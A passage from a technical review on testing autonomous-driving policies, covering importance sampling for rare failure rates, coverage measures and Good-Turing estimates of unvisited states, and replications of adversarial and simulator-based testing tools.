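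Uesato and colleagues reported a much larger saving for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate. In the median case over five trained policies, plain sampling needed 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the predictor needed five, a 198-fold saving. The saving in computing time was 27-fold, including five minutes to train the predictor. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, plain sampling needed 11,000 episodes and the weighted estimator needed 750, about 14 times fewer. A single bad track is enough to find a failure, but estimating the rate requires a proposal that includes all the kinds of track on which the policy fails.

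The method assumes that earlier versions of the policy fail in similar ways to the finished one. If early versions hit the wall in tight bends and the finished policy fails only by weaving on long straights, the predictor will give straights a very low $f(x)$. The proposal will then seldom sample them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that a predictor trained on weaker versions tends to overestimate the danger, which makes it less likely to miss failures like these.

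They also argue that the low variance of their estimates shows that the proposal covered all the failures, since a badly neglected failure would have had an enormous weight. This argument is weak on its own, because a failure that never appears adds nothing to the measured variance. Their check of the estimates against 5 million plain episodes is much better evidence. When such a check would take too much computation, they suggest running plain sampling alongside the weighted estimator and using the plain result if it contains several failures. At most, this doubles the computation.

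### Changing the odds at every step

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents *accelerated policy evaluation*, which learns a proposal that can change the disturbances at every time step. The method estimates $v(s)$, the probability of an eventual failure from state $s$, and multiplies the reference probability of each disturbance by $v(\text{next state})/v(\text{current state})$, counting $v$ as 1 once a failure has occurred.

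The two-step merge from the discussion of adaptive stress testing shows why this works. There, a gentle merge (probability 0.9) led to a collision with probability 0.02 and a sharp one (0.1) with probability 0.3, or 0.048 overall. The rule changes the probability of a gentle merge to 0.9 × 0.02/0.048 = 0.375 and that of a sharp merge to 0.625, and makes hard braking certain in both cases. The weights are

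$$\frac{0.9}{0.375}\times\frac{0.02}{1} = 0.048 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.1}{0.625}\times\frac{0.3}{1} = 0.048.$$

Both routes have the same weight, which equals the failure probability, so this step-by-step proposal is ideal. It stays ideal over any number of steps because each intermediate $v$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the weight and cancels. If the estimates of $v$ are wrong, the cancellation is imperfect, and errors can build up over a long episode.

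Xu and colleagues tested a learned policy only in a small grid world, where a deep Q-network had to avoid moving lava. The failure probability was about 0.4%, and the estimate settled after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. Their driving test used a car that turned left at an intersection at constant speed, with one other vehicle. In the harder version, where the true crash probability was 1.7 per million, the method used about 1,000 episodes, whereas plain sampling would need 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. But over five repetitions, the estimates averaged about 2.8 per million with a standard deviation of 2.9 per million, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude.

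Xu and colleagues also ran the cross-entropy method for comparison. It produced even more crashes than their own method in both versions of the intersection, but its estimates of the crash probability were close to zero, even in the easier version, where the true probability was 6.3%. They suspect that its proposal had concentrated on some of the failure modes and stopped exploring the rest. In the easier version, 100 plain episodes would have produced about six crashes, enough to show that the estimate was too low.

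### How a precise estimate can miss a failure mode

Suppose a policy has two failure modes. Mode A, a cut-in collision, has a probability of 0.0002 per episode, and mode B, a slow drift out of the lane, has a probability of 0.0001. The true failure rate is 0.0003. The proposal produces A in half of all runs and B in one run in a million. Both can still occur, so the estimator is unbiased.

Each A has a weight of 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004, and each B has a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100. In 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that B never appears. Without a B, the evaluator sees about 5,000 failures and reports a rate of 0.0002 with a relative standard error of 1%. The estimate looks precise but is a third too low.

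In the remaining 1% of cases, B usually appears once and adds 100/10,000 = 0.01, which makes the estimate about 34 times the true value. The true relative standard error is 333%, compared with 58% for plain sampling with the same number of runs. An evaluator who saw one B might dismiss it as an outlier, although it is the only sign of a missing failure mode.

As in the two-channel problem, ten repetitions would probably not reveal the error, since there is a 90% chance that B appears in none of them. Checking for a few dominant weights won't help either, since every recorded failure has the same weight. Comparison with plain sampling revealed the large underestimates from Innes and Ramamoorthy's importance samplers.

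Drawing half the episodes from the reference distribution reduces the error. The proposal then produces B about once in 20,000 runs, and B's weight falls from 100 to about 2. Ten thousand runs still have a 60% chance of missing B, but the true relative standard error drops to about 47%. The evaluator loses most of the apparent precision, because estimating A precisely was never enough to make the total precise.

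### A bound instead of an estimate

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a disturbance with a bell-curve distribution and failures at both extremes. It proves that sampling from a proposal centred on one extreme will very probably give the failure probability for that extreme alone, and that the omission can't be reliably detected from the error calculated from the runs. In a two-dimensional example with two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low in the same example.

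Their alternative, Deep-PrAE, aims for an upper bound on the failure probability. It rests on an assumption called *orthogonal monotonicity*: if some combination of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme still causes one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run simulations chosen by any search method and label each one as safe or failed.
2. For every safe run, treat all milder combinations of disturbances as safe too. If the policy copes with a car that merges 4 m closer than usual and brakes at 3 m/s², it must also cope with 2 m and 2 m/s².
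3. Train a neural network to separate safe from unsafe combinations, then tighten its threshold until everything it calls safe lies within the region from step 2. Everything else counts as a possible failure.
4. Find the most likely point in each part of this enlarged failure region, and use a proposal with a bell curve centred on each of these points.

The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability. The region includes even failure modes that the search missed, because no safe run has ruled them out. If the search was poor, the bound is too high, which is a safer error than an estimate that is too low. The bound comes from sampling, so it holds only with a stated confidence and within a small tolerance.

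Arief and colleagues tested a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, not a learned policy, as it followed another car for 60 seconds. The lead car's acceleration changed every four seconds, giving 15 disturbances. They say 1,000 runs with their method, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to judge whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months. Plain sampling found no crashes, so it could not confirm the bounds on the crash rate.

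Monotonicity is a strong assumption in traffic. A pedestrian who runs across the road faster may clear the lane before the car arrives, which makes the moderate disturbance the dangerous one. Arief and colleagues describe their own driving test as only close to monotonic, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. The method also assumes bell-curve disturbances, though they expect it to extend to mixtures of bell curves and to other distributions with few extreme values. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) develops the framework further, again to obtain bounds. For a learned policy, an evaluator would have to show that more extreme traffic is always at least as dangerous. A policy that brakes for a large disturbance but ignores a moderate one would violate that condition.

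## What does coverage of rare states measure, and when does branching bias it?

An importance sampler can miss a failure mode and still give a small estimated error, so it helps to know which situations the tests have reached. Coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests have visited. The same runs can cover 99% of one set and almost none of another, but researchers often don't state which set they used. Tahir and Alexander (2020), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 26 papers on testing self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems and found that 12 did not name their coverage criterion.

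### Coverage of what?

The most manageable set is a fixed list of situations. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, combined ten scenario categories, such as a cut-in, with 18 tags describing the surrounding vehicles. Their measure is

$$\text{coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{c \in C} \min\big(n, N(l,c)\big),$$

where $L$ is the set of tags, $C$ is the set of categories, and $N(l,c)$ counts the recorded scenarios in category $c$ that carry tag $l$. With $n$ = 1, the formula gives the share of the 180 combinations that occur at least once. Drone footage of German motorways, with more than 40,000 km of driving, scored 100% even with $n$ = 10. That figure describes the recordings, and no policy was under test.

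The same researchers also found that about 75% of the recorded time fell into at least one of their ten categories. Adding an eleventh category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise this to 100% without any new data. A high score can therefore reflect a broad list of categories as much as thorough data.

Instead of using a list, an evaluator can divide each state variable into bins and count the grid cells that the tests have entered. Coverage of state-action pairs also counts which actions the policy took in each cell. Gigaflow has twelve actions, so each cell has twelve pairs. A policy that strongly prefers one action in each state will leave most of those pairs empty however long it drives. The evaluator can fill them by forcing actions, but then the coverage no longer describes the policy's own behaviour.

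Coverage by probability is the chance that a new episode from the reference distribution stays within what the tests have already visited. It differs from the share of listed situations the tests have reached, and neither measure can replace the other. Suppose traffic consists of four situations: car-following (probability 0.95), an ordinary lane change (0.04), a close cut-in (0.0099), and a close cut-in followed by hard braking (0.0001). Tests that miss only the hard braking cover 75% of the list and 99.99% of the probability. Tests that miss only the lane change also cover 75% of the list but only 96% of the probability, even though they include the most dangerous situation.

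### Why nobody can fill the grid

Dividing the range of each of the 20 numbers observed in Du and Driggs-Campbell's highway test into ten bins gives a grid of 10²⁰ cells. In training, Gigaflow computed about 4.4 billion time steps per hour. At that speed, filling the grid would take 2.6 million years even if every step landed in a new cell. A more ordinary test, with a million episodes of 100 recorded states each, could reach at most one trillionth of the cells.

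Much of the grid is unreachable because it includes cells in which two cars overlap. A fair measure of coverage would divide by the number of reachable cells, which nobody knows.

Keeping fewer variables makes the grid manageable. Gap, closing speed and sideways distance, with ten bins each, make only 1,000 cells. But one cell then includes both wet and dry roads, and both drivers about to brake and drivers about to accelerate. A single uneventful run counts as covering all of these. De Gelder and colleagues chose broad categories, which lose this kind of detail, because they wanted a measure that can reach 100% in practice.

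### Kusari's map of visited states

Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get around the huge grid by flattening the states onto a two-dimensional map. The resulting measure, *Approximate Pseudo-Coverage*, works as follows:

1. Collect the states that the policy visits during a set number of training episodes.
2. Project them onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar states close together.
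3. Lay a grid over the area that the points span, and mark the occupied cells.
4. Empty the collection, repeat the procedure for the next batch of episodes, and add the newly occupied cells to the earlier ones.

The measure is the fraction of grid cells that are occupied. Kusari calls it a pseudo-coverage because a higher value is meant to be better, but it doesn't equal the share of the real state space covered.

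A second program chooses where each training episode starts in order to raise this number. Early in training, it mostly grows a *rapidly exploring random tree*. It draws a random state, finds the nearest state already in the tree, and adds a new state a fixed distance from that one. The new state becomes the next starting state. Later, it more often takes the starting state with the highest score so far and changes it slightly.

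Kusari tested both programs on Cartpole, a standard exercise in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. Over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes, choosing the starting states raised the pseudo-coverage by 19.5% and the reward per episode by 42.3%. But the reward in Cartpole is the time the pole stays up, so a higher reward also means longer episodes and more recorded states, which may explain some of the extra coverage. The evidence from driving is much weaker, because Kusari compared only a single highway run with and without the chosen starting states, and reports an improvement without giving its size.

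The measure describes the data a policy was trained on, not how well anyone has tested it. The policy may have passed through a cell thousands of times in training and still crash there, and a test may never enter that cell.

The denominator is also a problem because it depends on the states visited. Suppose the points span a grid of 10 by 10 cells and occupy 40 of them, for a score of 40%. The policy then visits one very unusual state, whose point lies far to the right of the others and stretches the grid to 20 by 10. Now 41 of 200 cells are occupied, and the score drops to 20.5%, even though the policy has added the kind of rare state that a coverage measure should reward.

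Adding up the batches causes an error in the opposite direction. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring states together, but a rotated or mirrored map does this equally well, so two separately fitted maps need not share coordinates. A cell that holds close cut-ins in one batch may hold open road in the next. Suppose two batches contain the same states, and each occupies 40% of the grid. If the second map places them independently of the first, the combined score will be about 1 − 0.6² = 64%, although the second batch contains nothing new. Fitting the projection once, on a fixed set of states, and keeping the grid fixed would avoid both errors, but this requires a projection that can place new states on the old map, which standard t-SNE can't do.

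### Random tests can cover more and find less

Two driving-related measures from 2025 don't use projections. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides the settings of a test scenario, such as starting positions, into a grid and counts the cells covered. The paper tests five systems, including a reinforcement-learning driving policy in CARLA. With 600 tests each, DiCriTest covered 42 cells for that policy and an earlier tool, MDPFuzz, covered nine. These counts allow a comparison between the tools but don't show what share of the grid was covered.

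The definition is also somewhat unclear about what the counts mean. The formula counts every cell where a test took place, but Chu and colleagues describe the result as the spread of the *critical* scenarios, in which the system failed or ran out of permitted attempts. The numbers for ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for drones and small aircraft, fit this description better than they fit the formula. The table lists the published cell counts alongside the numbers of critical scenarios, two of which are calculated from published percentages.

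| Method, 100,000 tests each | Critical scenarios | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 358 | 303 |
| MDPFuzz | 799 | 98 |
| DiCriTest | 973 | 135 |

If the cells counted are those with critical scenarios, DiCriTest found almost three times as many critical scenarios as random testing, but in fewer than half as many cells. An engineer who wants a varied list of faults might prefer the random tests. The pattern was similar for a group of cooperating robots, but for a walking robot DiCriTest covered the most cells. Chu and colleagues did not run random tests in CARLA, so it's unclear which pattern holds for driving.

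*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured how varied the test traffic was. Simulated pedestrians stood beside a straight 99 m road, and a test counted as interesting if one stepped in front of the car while it could still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian, random movement gave by far the highest coverage of actions and high coverage of situations. But only 3.8% of those tests were interesting, compared with 16.0% for a pedestrian trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning.

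The comparison of situations is slightly biased against the trained pedestrian. Each test ended as soon as it became interesting, so the more successful pedestrian had less time to collect situations. Franco-Vivo also ignored whether the car passed or failed, because the study was about the pedestrians. The coverage figures therefore can't support a claim about any driving policy.

### Estimating what no run has visited

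None of these measures gives the probability of situations the tests have missed. Ecologists estimate a similar quantity, the probability that the next insect in a trap belongs to a species they haven't caught yet. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied such methods to software testing, treating test inputs as animals and program behaviours as species. In a driving test, each run would be an animal and the cell it lands in would be its species.

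Suppose the evaluator records one state per run, say the one with the smallest gap, so that every run belongs to exactly one cell. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the unseen probability is

$$\hat U = \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and $n_1$ is the number of cells seen exactly once. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, traces the formula to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

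The estimate works by treating each run as if it had come last. That run would have opened a new cell only if no other run had landed in the same cell, which means the cell was seen exactly once. If 1,000 runs include 20 such cells, 20 of the runs would have opened a new cell had they come last, so the chance that the next run opens one is about 2%. If cell $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of the estimate over $N$ runs is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, and the expected unseen probability is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$. For rare cells the two are almost identical.

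The 2% Good-Turing estimate applies only to the chosen grid. Merging cells can lower it, and with a single cell it would be zero. It also isn't a failure probability, since a policy can pass one run in a cell and crash in the next. Böhme's framework handles this by treating a bug as a species of its own, so the chance of seeing a new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug. An evaluator could do the same by making "collision" part of a cell's label. But if none of the 1,000 runs crashed, that alone bounds the collision probability at 0.3% with 95% confidence, well below 2%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the tests have covered most of the traffic.

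Real episodes pass through many cells, which inflates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a program's 100th run enters a long stretch of code that no earlier run had reached. The number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula returns 1,021/100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. One strange drive likewise counts once, even if it adds 60 new cells. In tests on eight programs, this version's median error was about a fifth of the original formula's.

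### What 500 branched runs do to the estimate

Suppose the evaluator in the example, who has 1,000 plain runs and 20 cells seen once, adds 500 runs that branch from snapshots near rare cells. These runs revisit 15 of the 20 cells and reach no new ones. That leaves five cells seen only once in 1,500 runs, so the formula gives 5/1,500 = 0.33%.

The tests have visited the same cells as before, so the unseen probability has not changed. If it was 2%, the new estimate is six times too low.

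The formula assumes that all runs are independent draws from the reference distribution. Branched runs aren't independent, because they share a past with their parent. They also don't follow the reference distribution, because they start so close to a rare cell that they are much more likely to land in it than an ordinary run is. A second visit to a cell suggests that the cell isn't so rare if it comes from an ordinary run, but if it comes from a branched run, it shows only that the snapshot was nearby.

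Finding no new cells is just as misleading. If the unseen probability is 2%, 500 plain runs have only a 1 in 24,000 chance of reaching no new cell, but 500 branched runs that stay near their snapshots could easily reach none.

Branching can also push the estimate up. If the 500 runs never revisit the 20 rare cells but reach 100 new ones, each once, the formula gives 120/1,500 = 8%. This is four times the original estimate, even though the unseen probability has gone down.

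Software testers face the same problem. A *greybox fuzzer* feeds a program altered inputs and keeps any that reach new code to alter again, much as Go-Explore keeps an archive of states. Böhme's 2018 study found that ecological estimators worked reasonably well on one such fuzzer. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who trusts them may stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

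Existing corrections for this bias are crude. Lee and Böhme tried three on greybox fuzzing of eight programs. One gave estimates at least a hundred times too low for every program. Another's estimates were typically about 70 times too high, and those from Lee and Böhme's own correction were typically about 33 times too high.

A driving evaluator is in a better position than someone running a fuzzer, because the reference distribution in a driving test stays fixed and the evaluator can always draw more plain episodes from it. Fuzzing estimates concern the inputs the fuzzer will generate next, and the distribution of those inputs changes as the fuzzer adapts.

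### Repairing the estimate

At a minimum, an evaluator can report plain and branched runs separately. In the example, the evaluator would report an estimated unseen probability of 2% from 1,000 plain runs, and that 500 branched runs revisited 15 rare cells without finding new ones. This avoids the false estimate of 0.33% but leaves the branched runs out of the estimate entirely.

Weighting the branched runs, as for a failure rate, helps to estimate how probable a *visited* cell is, but the weights can't be used to estimate how much is missing. The weights of all the runs add up to the original number of episodes, and every run lies in a visited cell by definition, so the weighted coverage is always 100%.

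Counting independent ancestors works better. If each of the 15 revisited cells was reached only by one plain run and that run's branches, it still has a single ancestor. All 20 cells then count as seen once, and the estimate returns to 20/1,000 = 2%.

If the branches also open new cells, the evaluator can treat each plain episode and all its branches as one sample. The share of samples that contain at least one cell found in no other sample then estimates the chance that another episode *with its branches* would reach something new. That chance is at least as high as for a plain episode alone, so the estimate is cautious when applied to plain episodes. But the rule for choosing branch points must stay fixed and depend only on the current episode. Go-Explore and adaptive stress testing don't meet this condition, because they choose branch points using what earlier runs found.

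After any search, an evaluator can estimate the probability that an episode lands outside the visited cells by running fresh plain episodes and counting how many do. If 20 of 1,000 do, the estimate is about 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The estimate is valid as long as the evaluator fixes the grid beforehand and doesn't use the fresh episodes to guide the search. However, plain sampling needs many episodes to show that this probability is very small. Even if none of the 1,000 episodes lands outside, the 95% upper bound is still 0.3%.

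### Can traffic produce an edited state?

All of this assumes that the visited states can occur. That holds for snapshots from a plain episode, because the simulator produced them, but it may not hold for states that someone has edited directly. Kusari's random tree changes the positions of the vehicles on the highway, and the paper describes no check that ordinary driving could lead to the new arrangement.

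Impossible states such as two cars in the same place are easy to reject, but an edited state can be physically possible and still be one that the tested policy may never reach. Suppose an evaluator edits the cut-in so that the merging car is 3 m ahead at 14 m/s and the tested car is still driving at 20 m/s. Avoiding contact would take 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 m/s² of braking, more than the 5 m/s² limit of Gigaflow's vehicles, so every continuation ends in a crash unless the car can change lanes. Yet a policy that starts braking as soon as the other car begins to merge might never get that close at that speed. Reachability therefore depends on the policy as well as the traffic, and the evaluator has to check it again after retraining.

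An edited state also has no history. A policy with memory therefore either acts on observations from before the edit or, if the evaluator clears its memory, starts with less information than it would have had on the road.

The strongest check is to find a route to the edited state from ordinary conditions. The evaluator can do this with adaptive stress testing, using the edited state as the target instead of a crash and allowing only disturbances that the reference distribution permits. If the search succeeds, its recorded run provides a real snapshot that includes the policy's memory, and the evaluator can branch from that instead of the edited copy. Because positions and speeds are continuous, the search will only come close to the target, so the evaluator also has to decide how close is close enough.

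If the search doesn't reach a state, the state may be unreachable, or the search may have been too short. The evaluator can still use the state to test how the policy performs in an emergency, but should leave it out of the coverage figure until a run from ordinary starting conditions reaches it.

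## Do the reported gains and failures hold up elsewhere?

Developers usually measure their own search method's advantage in one simulator, against baselines they set up. Independent checks are rare. In one, most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers changed a single setting.

### A replication that ended in a tie

In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand presented MORLOT, a program that uses reinforcement learning to make a driving system fail. At each step of a simulated drive in CARLA, it makes one small change, for example to the throttle of the vehicle in front, a pedestrian's speed or the fog. The researchers used it to test TransFuser, a neural driving system that had learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. TransFuser had to meet six requirements: keep its lane, avoid the vehicle in front, avoid a pedestrian, avoid fixed objects, finish in time and obey traffic rules. Haq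 and colleagues reported that MORLOT made TransFuser violate more of these requirements than random changes did in the same time.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with the original code. They ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours per run. They found a setting in the code that controls how violations are detected. MORLOT got credit for every collision the simulator's sensors registered, but by default the random baseline got credit only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In most collisions, that distance came close to zero without reaching it.

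The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Without the sensors, the random baseline had no recorded collisions with the vehicle in front on any route, but with them it had 9.2 per run on the left turn alone. Giamattei and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods once both used the sensors.

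They also looked into why MORLOT had learned so little. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. MORLOT described a state by 19 exact numbers, such as positions and speeds, so it rarely met the same state twice and could seldom reuse what it had learned. After breaking the easy requirements, it also wasted much of its remaining time trying to make TransFuser hit a fixed object, which no run ever achieved. This happened because MORLOT keeps one table per requirement and follows the unbroken requirement with the highest current reward, and the reward for getting TransFuser close to a fixed object was high.

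In a redesign, Giamattei and colleagues replaced the tables with a deep Q-network and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random changes on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left turn. The network received a small reward at every step for bringing the two vehicles closer and a very large one for a collision. It learned to bring them close without a collision on the left turn. The random changes mostly cancelled out, so the vehicle in front kept going straight, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked the lane.

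The redesign found more collisions but not clearly more kinds of collision. On every route, TransFuser crashed because the vehicle in front had stopped partly in its lane. On the two routes where the network did better, it mostly steered that vehicle into obstacles on the right. An engineer would probably learn as much from the first few of these crashes as from all of them.

### More failures per simulation, fewer per hour

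Which method does better can also depend on how effort is measured. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with the cross-entropy method. An adversarial car drove ahead of several cars under rule-based control and tried to make them violate their safety distances while staying safe itself. The first three numbers in each row come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them.

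| Road | Search method | Failures per 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| One lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Chang and colleagues call reinforcement learning more sample-efficient on the multi-lane road, and it did find more failures per simulation. But the cross-entropy method found 2.5 times as many failures per hour as reinforcement learning. The paper does not report how long the learning agent trained, and including that time could only lower its hourly rate. The experiment also had no random baseline, so it can't show whether either method beats random sampling.

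They also conclude that reinforcement learning found more realistic failures. Their measure compares the adversary's driving with an ordinary driver's, and lower values mean more realistic. On the one-lane road, reinforcement learning scored 0.88 and the cross-entropy method 1.07, but the standard deviations over four repetitions were 0.61 and 0.77, so the difference could easily be chance.

### What a fair budget includes

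Counting simulator steps is fairer than counting runs, because a continuation from a snapshot may last ten seconds and a whole episode six minutes. If the evaluator branches by replay, the count should include the steps repeated to reach each branching point. It should also include discarded runs, which made up most of the attempts behind *BranchDrive*.

The search's own training is easier to overlook. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold, on the log of the tested policy's training. The tool uses this model to predict episodes from many starting configurations and runs only the most promising ones in the simulator. It doesn't branch mid-run. All three tested policies were trained with reinforcement learning, and two of them drove vehicles. In Parking, a car has to reach a free slot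 without hitting parked cars, and in DonkeyCar, a car follows a track using camera images.

Every method in the comparison got 50 simulator runs per search. On DonkeyCar, the best version of DreamTest found 12.2 new failures on average, the best competing combination of prediction model and search found 6.8, and random testing found fewer than one. The random-testing result is suspiciously low. When Xu and colleagues re-ran the logged tracks with the finished policy, it failed on 12.8% of them, so 50 similar tracks should produce about six failures. The random tracks may have been easier than the logged ones. If random testing had found six failures, DreamTest would have found about twice as many, rather than more than twelve times as many.

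That version of DreamTest also uses ten world models, each of which takes about an hour to train. A complete DonkeyCar search with 50 simulator runs takes at most half an hour, so at least 1,000 random runs would fit into the ten hours of training. These would yield about 128 failures if 12.8% of them failed, but fewer than 20 at the rate reported for random testing. Training the models is easier to justify when the simulator is slower or when many searches can use the same models, though each new policy requires new ones.

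The comparison handles repeated failures well. One DonkeyCar search started from failures in the training log and produced 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33.0 were exact copies of logged failures. Xu and colleagues counted only the remaining 3.8. They also checked whether logged failures were out of date, since a policy keeps improving after a failure enters the log. In Parking, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4% when they re-ran the logged cases with the finished policy.

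Removing exact copies of failures leaves near copies, so Xu and colleagues grouped the failures by the path the car took and counted how many groups each method reached. The result depends on how finely the paths are divided, so they repeated the count with every number of groups from 2 to 40. On DonkeyCar, several competing methods reached more groups than DreamTest when there were few groups, but DreamTest led when there were many.

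### Do failures recur in another simulator?

Some failures come from the simulator instead of the driving system. In the earlier experiments with crude and detailed simulators, the adversary could adjust a crash until it also occurred in the second simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, asked whether a test that fails in one simulator also fails in another without adjustment.

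Three lane-keeping systems, all trained by imitation, were tested in the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. Each test was a road without traffic, and a system failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane. In one example, on a 70 m road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two simulators.

Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures in one simulator, then re-ran a selection of them five times in each of two others. They counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time, and on average 47% did. Their method, MultiSim, runs each test in two simulators during the search and favours tests on which the two agree. Of the failures it found, 70% recurred in the third simulator, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results.

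These averages combine very different results. With BeamNG and Donkey as the simulator pair, 99% of failures recurred for one system and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third. BeamNG and Udacity were the better pair for that system, with 80% of failures recurring. An evaluator testing a new policy can't tell in advance which pair will work.

The higher share of valid failures doesn't always mean that more valid failures are found. For one system, searching in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators did, along with many more invalid ones. If re-running a test takes little time and computing power, searching in one simulator and checking the results afterwards may be good enough.

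Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers gave all three the same asphalt, grass and sunny weather, so none could reproduce a failure caused by rain or low sun. Favouring failures on which the simulators agree may even lead researchers to discard a real fault that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

The 47% is also not the policy's failure rate in another simulator. Suppose a policy fails 100 of 10,000 tests in simulator A, and 47 of those failures recur in simulator B. If the policy also fails 200 tests in B that it passed in A, its failure rate in B is 2.47%, more than twice its rate in A. Re-running only the failures from A would miss those 200.

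### Starting from real recordings

Starting from recordings of real roads can make a test more realistic. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage test that does this. The planner first plans four seconds of driving from a recorded moment. It then plans again from about a dozen synthetic views of the scene four seconds later, which differ in the car's position, heading and speed. The researchers render these views from the recording before the test begins.

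The test gives more weight to views close to where the first plan ended:

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the starting position of view $i$, $\hat{x}$ is the end of the first plan, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The test divides each weight by their sum and multiplies the weighted average by the score from the first stage. This resembles branching with all the branch points prepared in advance. But the weights measure distance instead of probability, so the result is a driving score and not a failure rate.

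Cao and colleagues compared these scores with full closed-loop simulation, in which every action affects the planner's next input. Across 83 planners, the correlation was 0.89 ($R^2$ = 0.8), compared with $R^2$ = 0.7 for the best single-stage test. The two-stage test needed 13 planner calls per scene, compared with 80 for the full simulation, but preparing the synthetic views takes one to two hours per scene.

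With an $R^2$ of 0.8, the typical prediction error is about 45% of the spread between planners. That is accurate enough to tell a good planner from a bad one, but hardly accurate enough to choose between two versions of the same policy. Ten of the 83 planners were very simple ones that follow fixed rules of motion, and including them probably makes the correlation higher than it would be among competitive planners alone.

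The planners in this comparison received exact positions instead of camera images, so the correlation doesn't test the rendered views. Cao and colleagues checked those separately with a camera-based system trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on real views and 61.0 on synthetic copies of them, which suggests that the rendering reduced performance only slightly.

These results don't establish a link to accidents on real roads, and Cao and colleagues say they don't claim one. The surrounding cars in their test follow simple rules, and in the second stage they keep strictly to the centre of their lane, so the test can't show how a planner handles a neighbouring car that drifts towards it.

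### Failures in an imagined episode

DreamTest replaces most of the simulation with a learned copy that has to predict both the world and the policy's actions, so its results depend on how accurate that copy is. Xu and colleagues compared the episodes it generated with real simulator runs. They measured the match between actions with $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match, and the trajectory errors in standardised units after 30 steps.

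| | Parking | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of the predicted actions | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Trajectory error, DreamTest | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Trajectory error, assuming nothing changes | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Trajectory error, using the average training trajectory | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation of episode lengths | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On Parking, the imagined trajectories are clearly better than both simple guesses. On DonkeyCar, where the policy drives from camera images, they are only 8% better than the average trajectory. The imagined car also sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. This pushes the failure scores towards zero, but the dangerous tracks can still rank above the safe ones.

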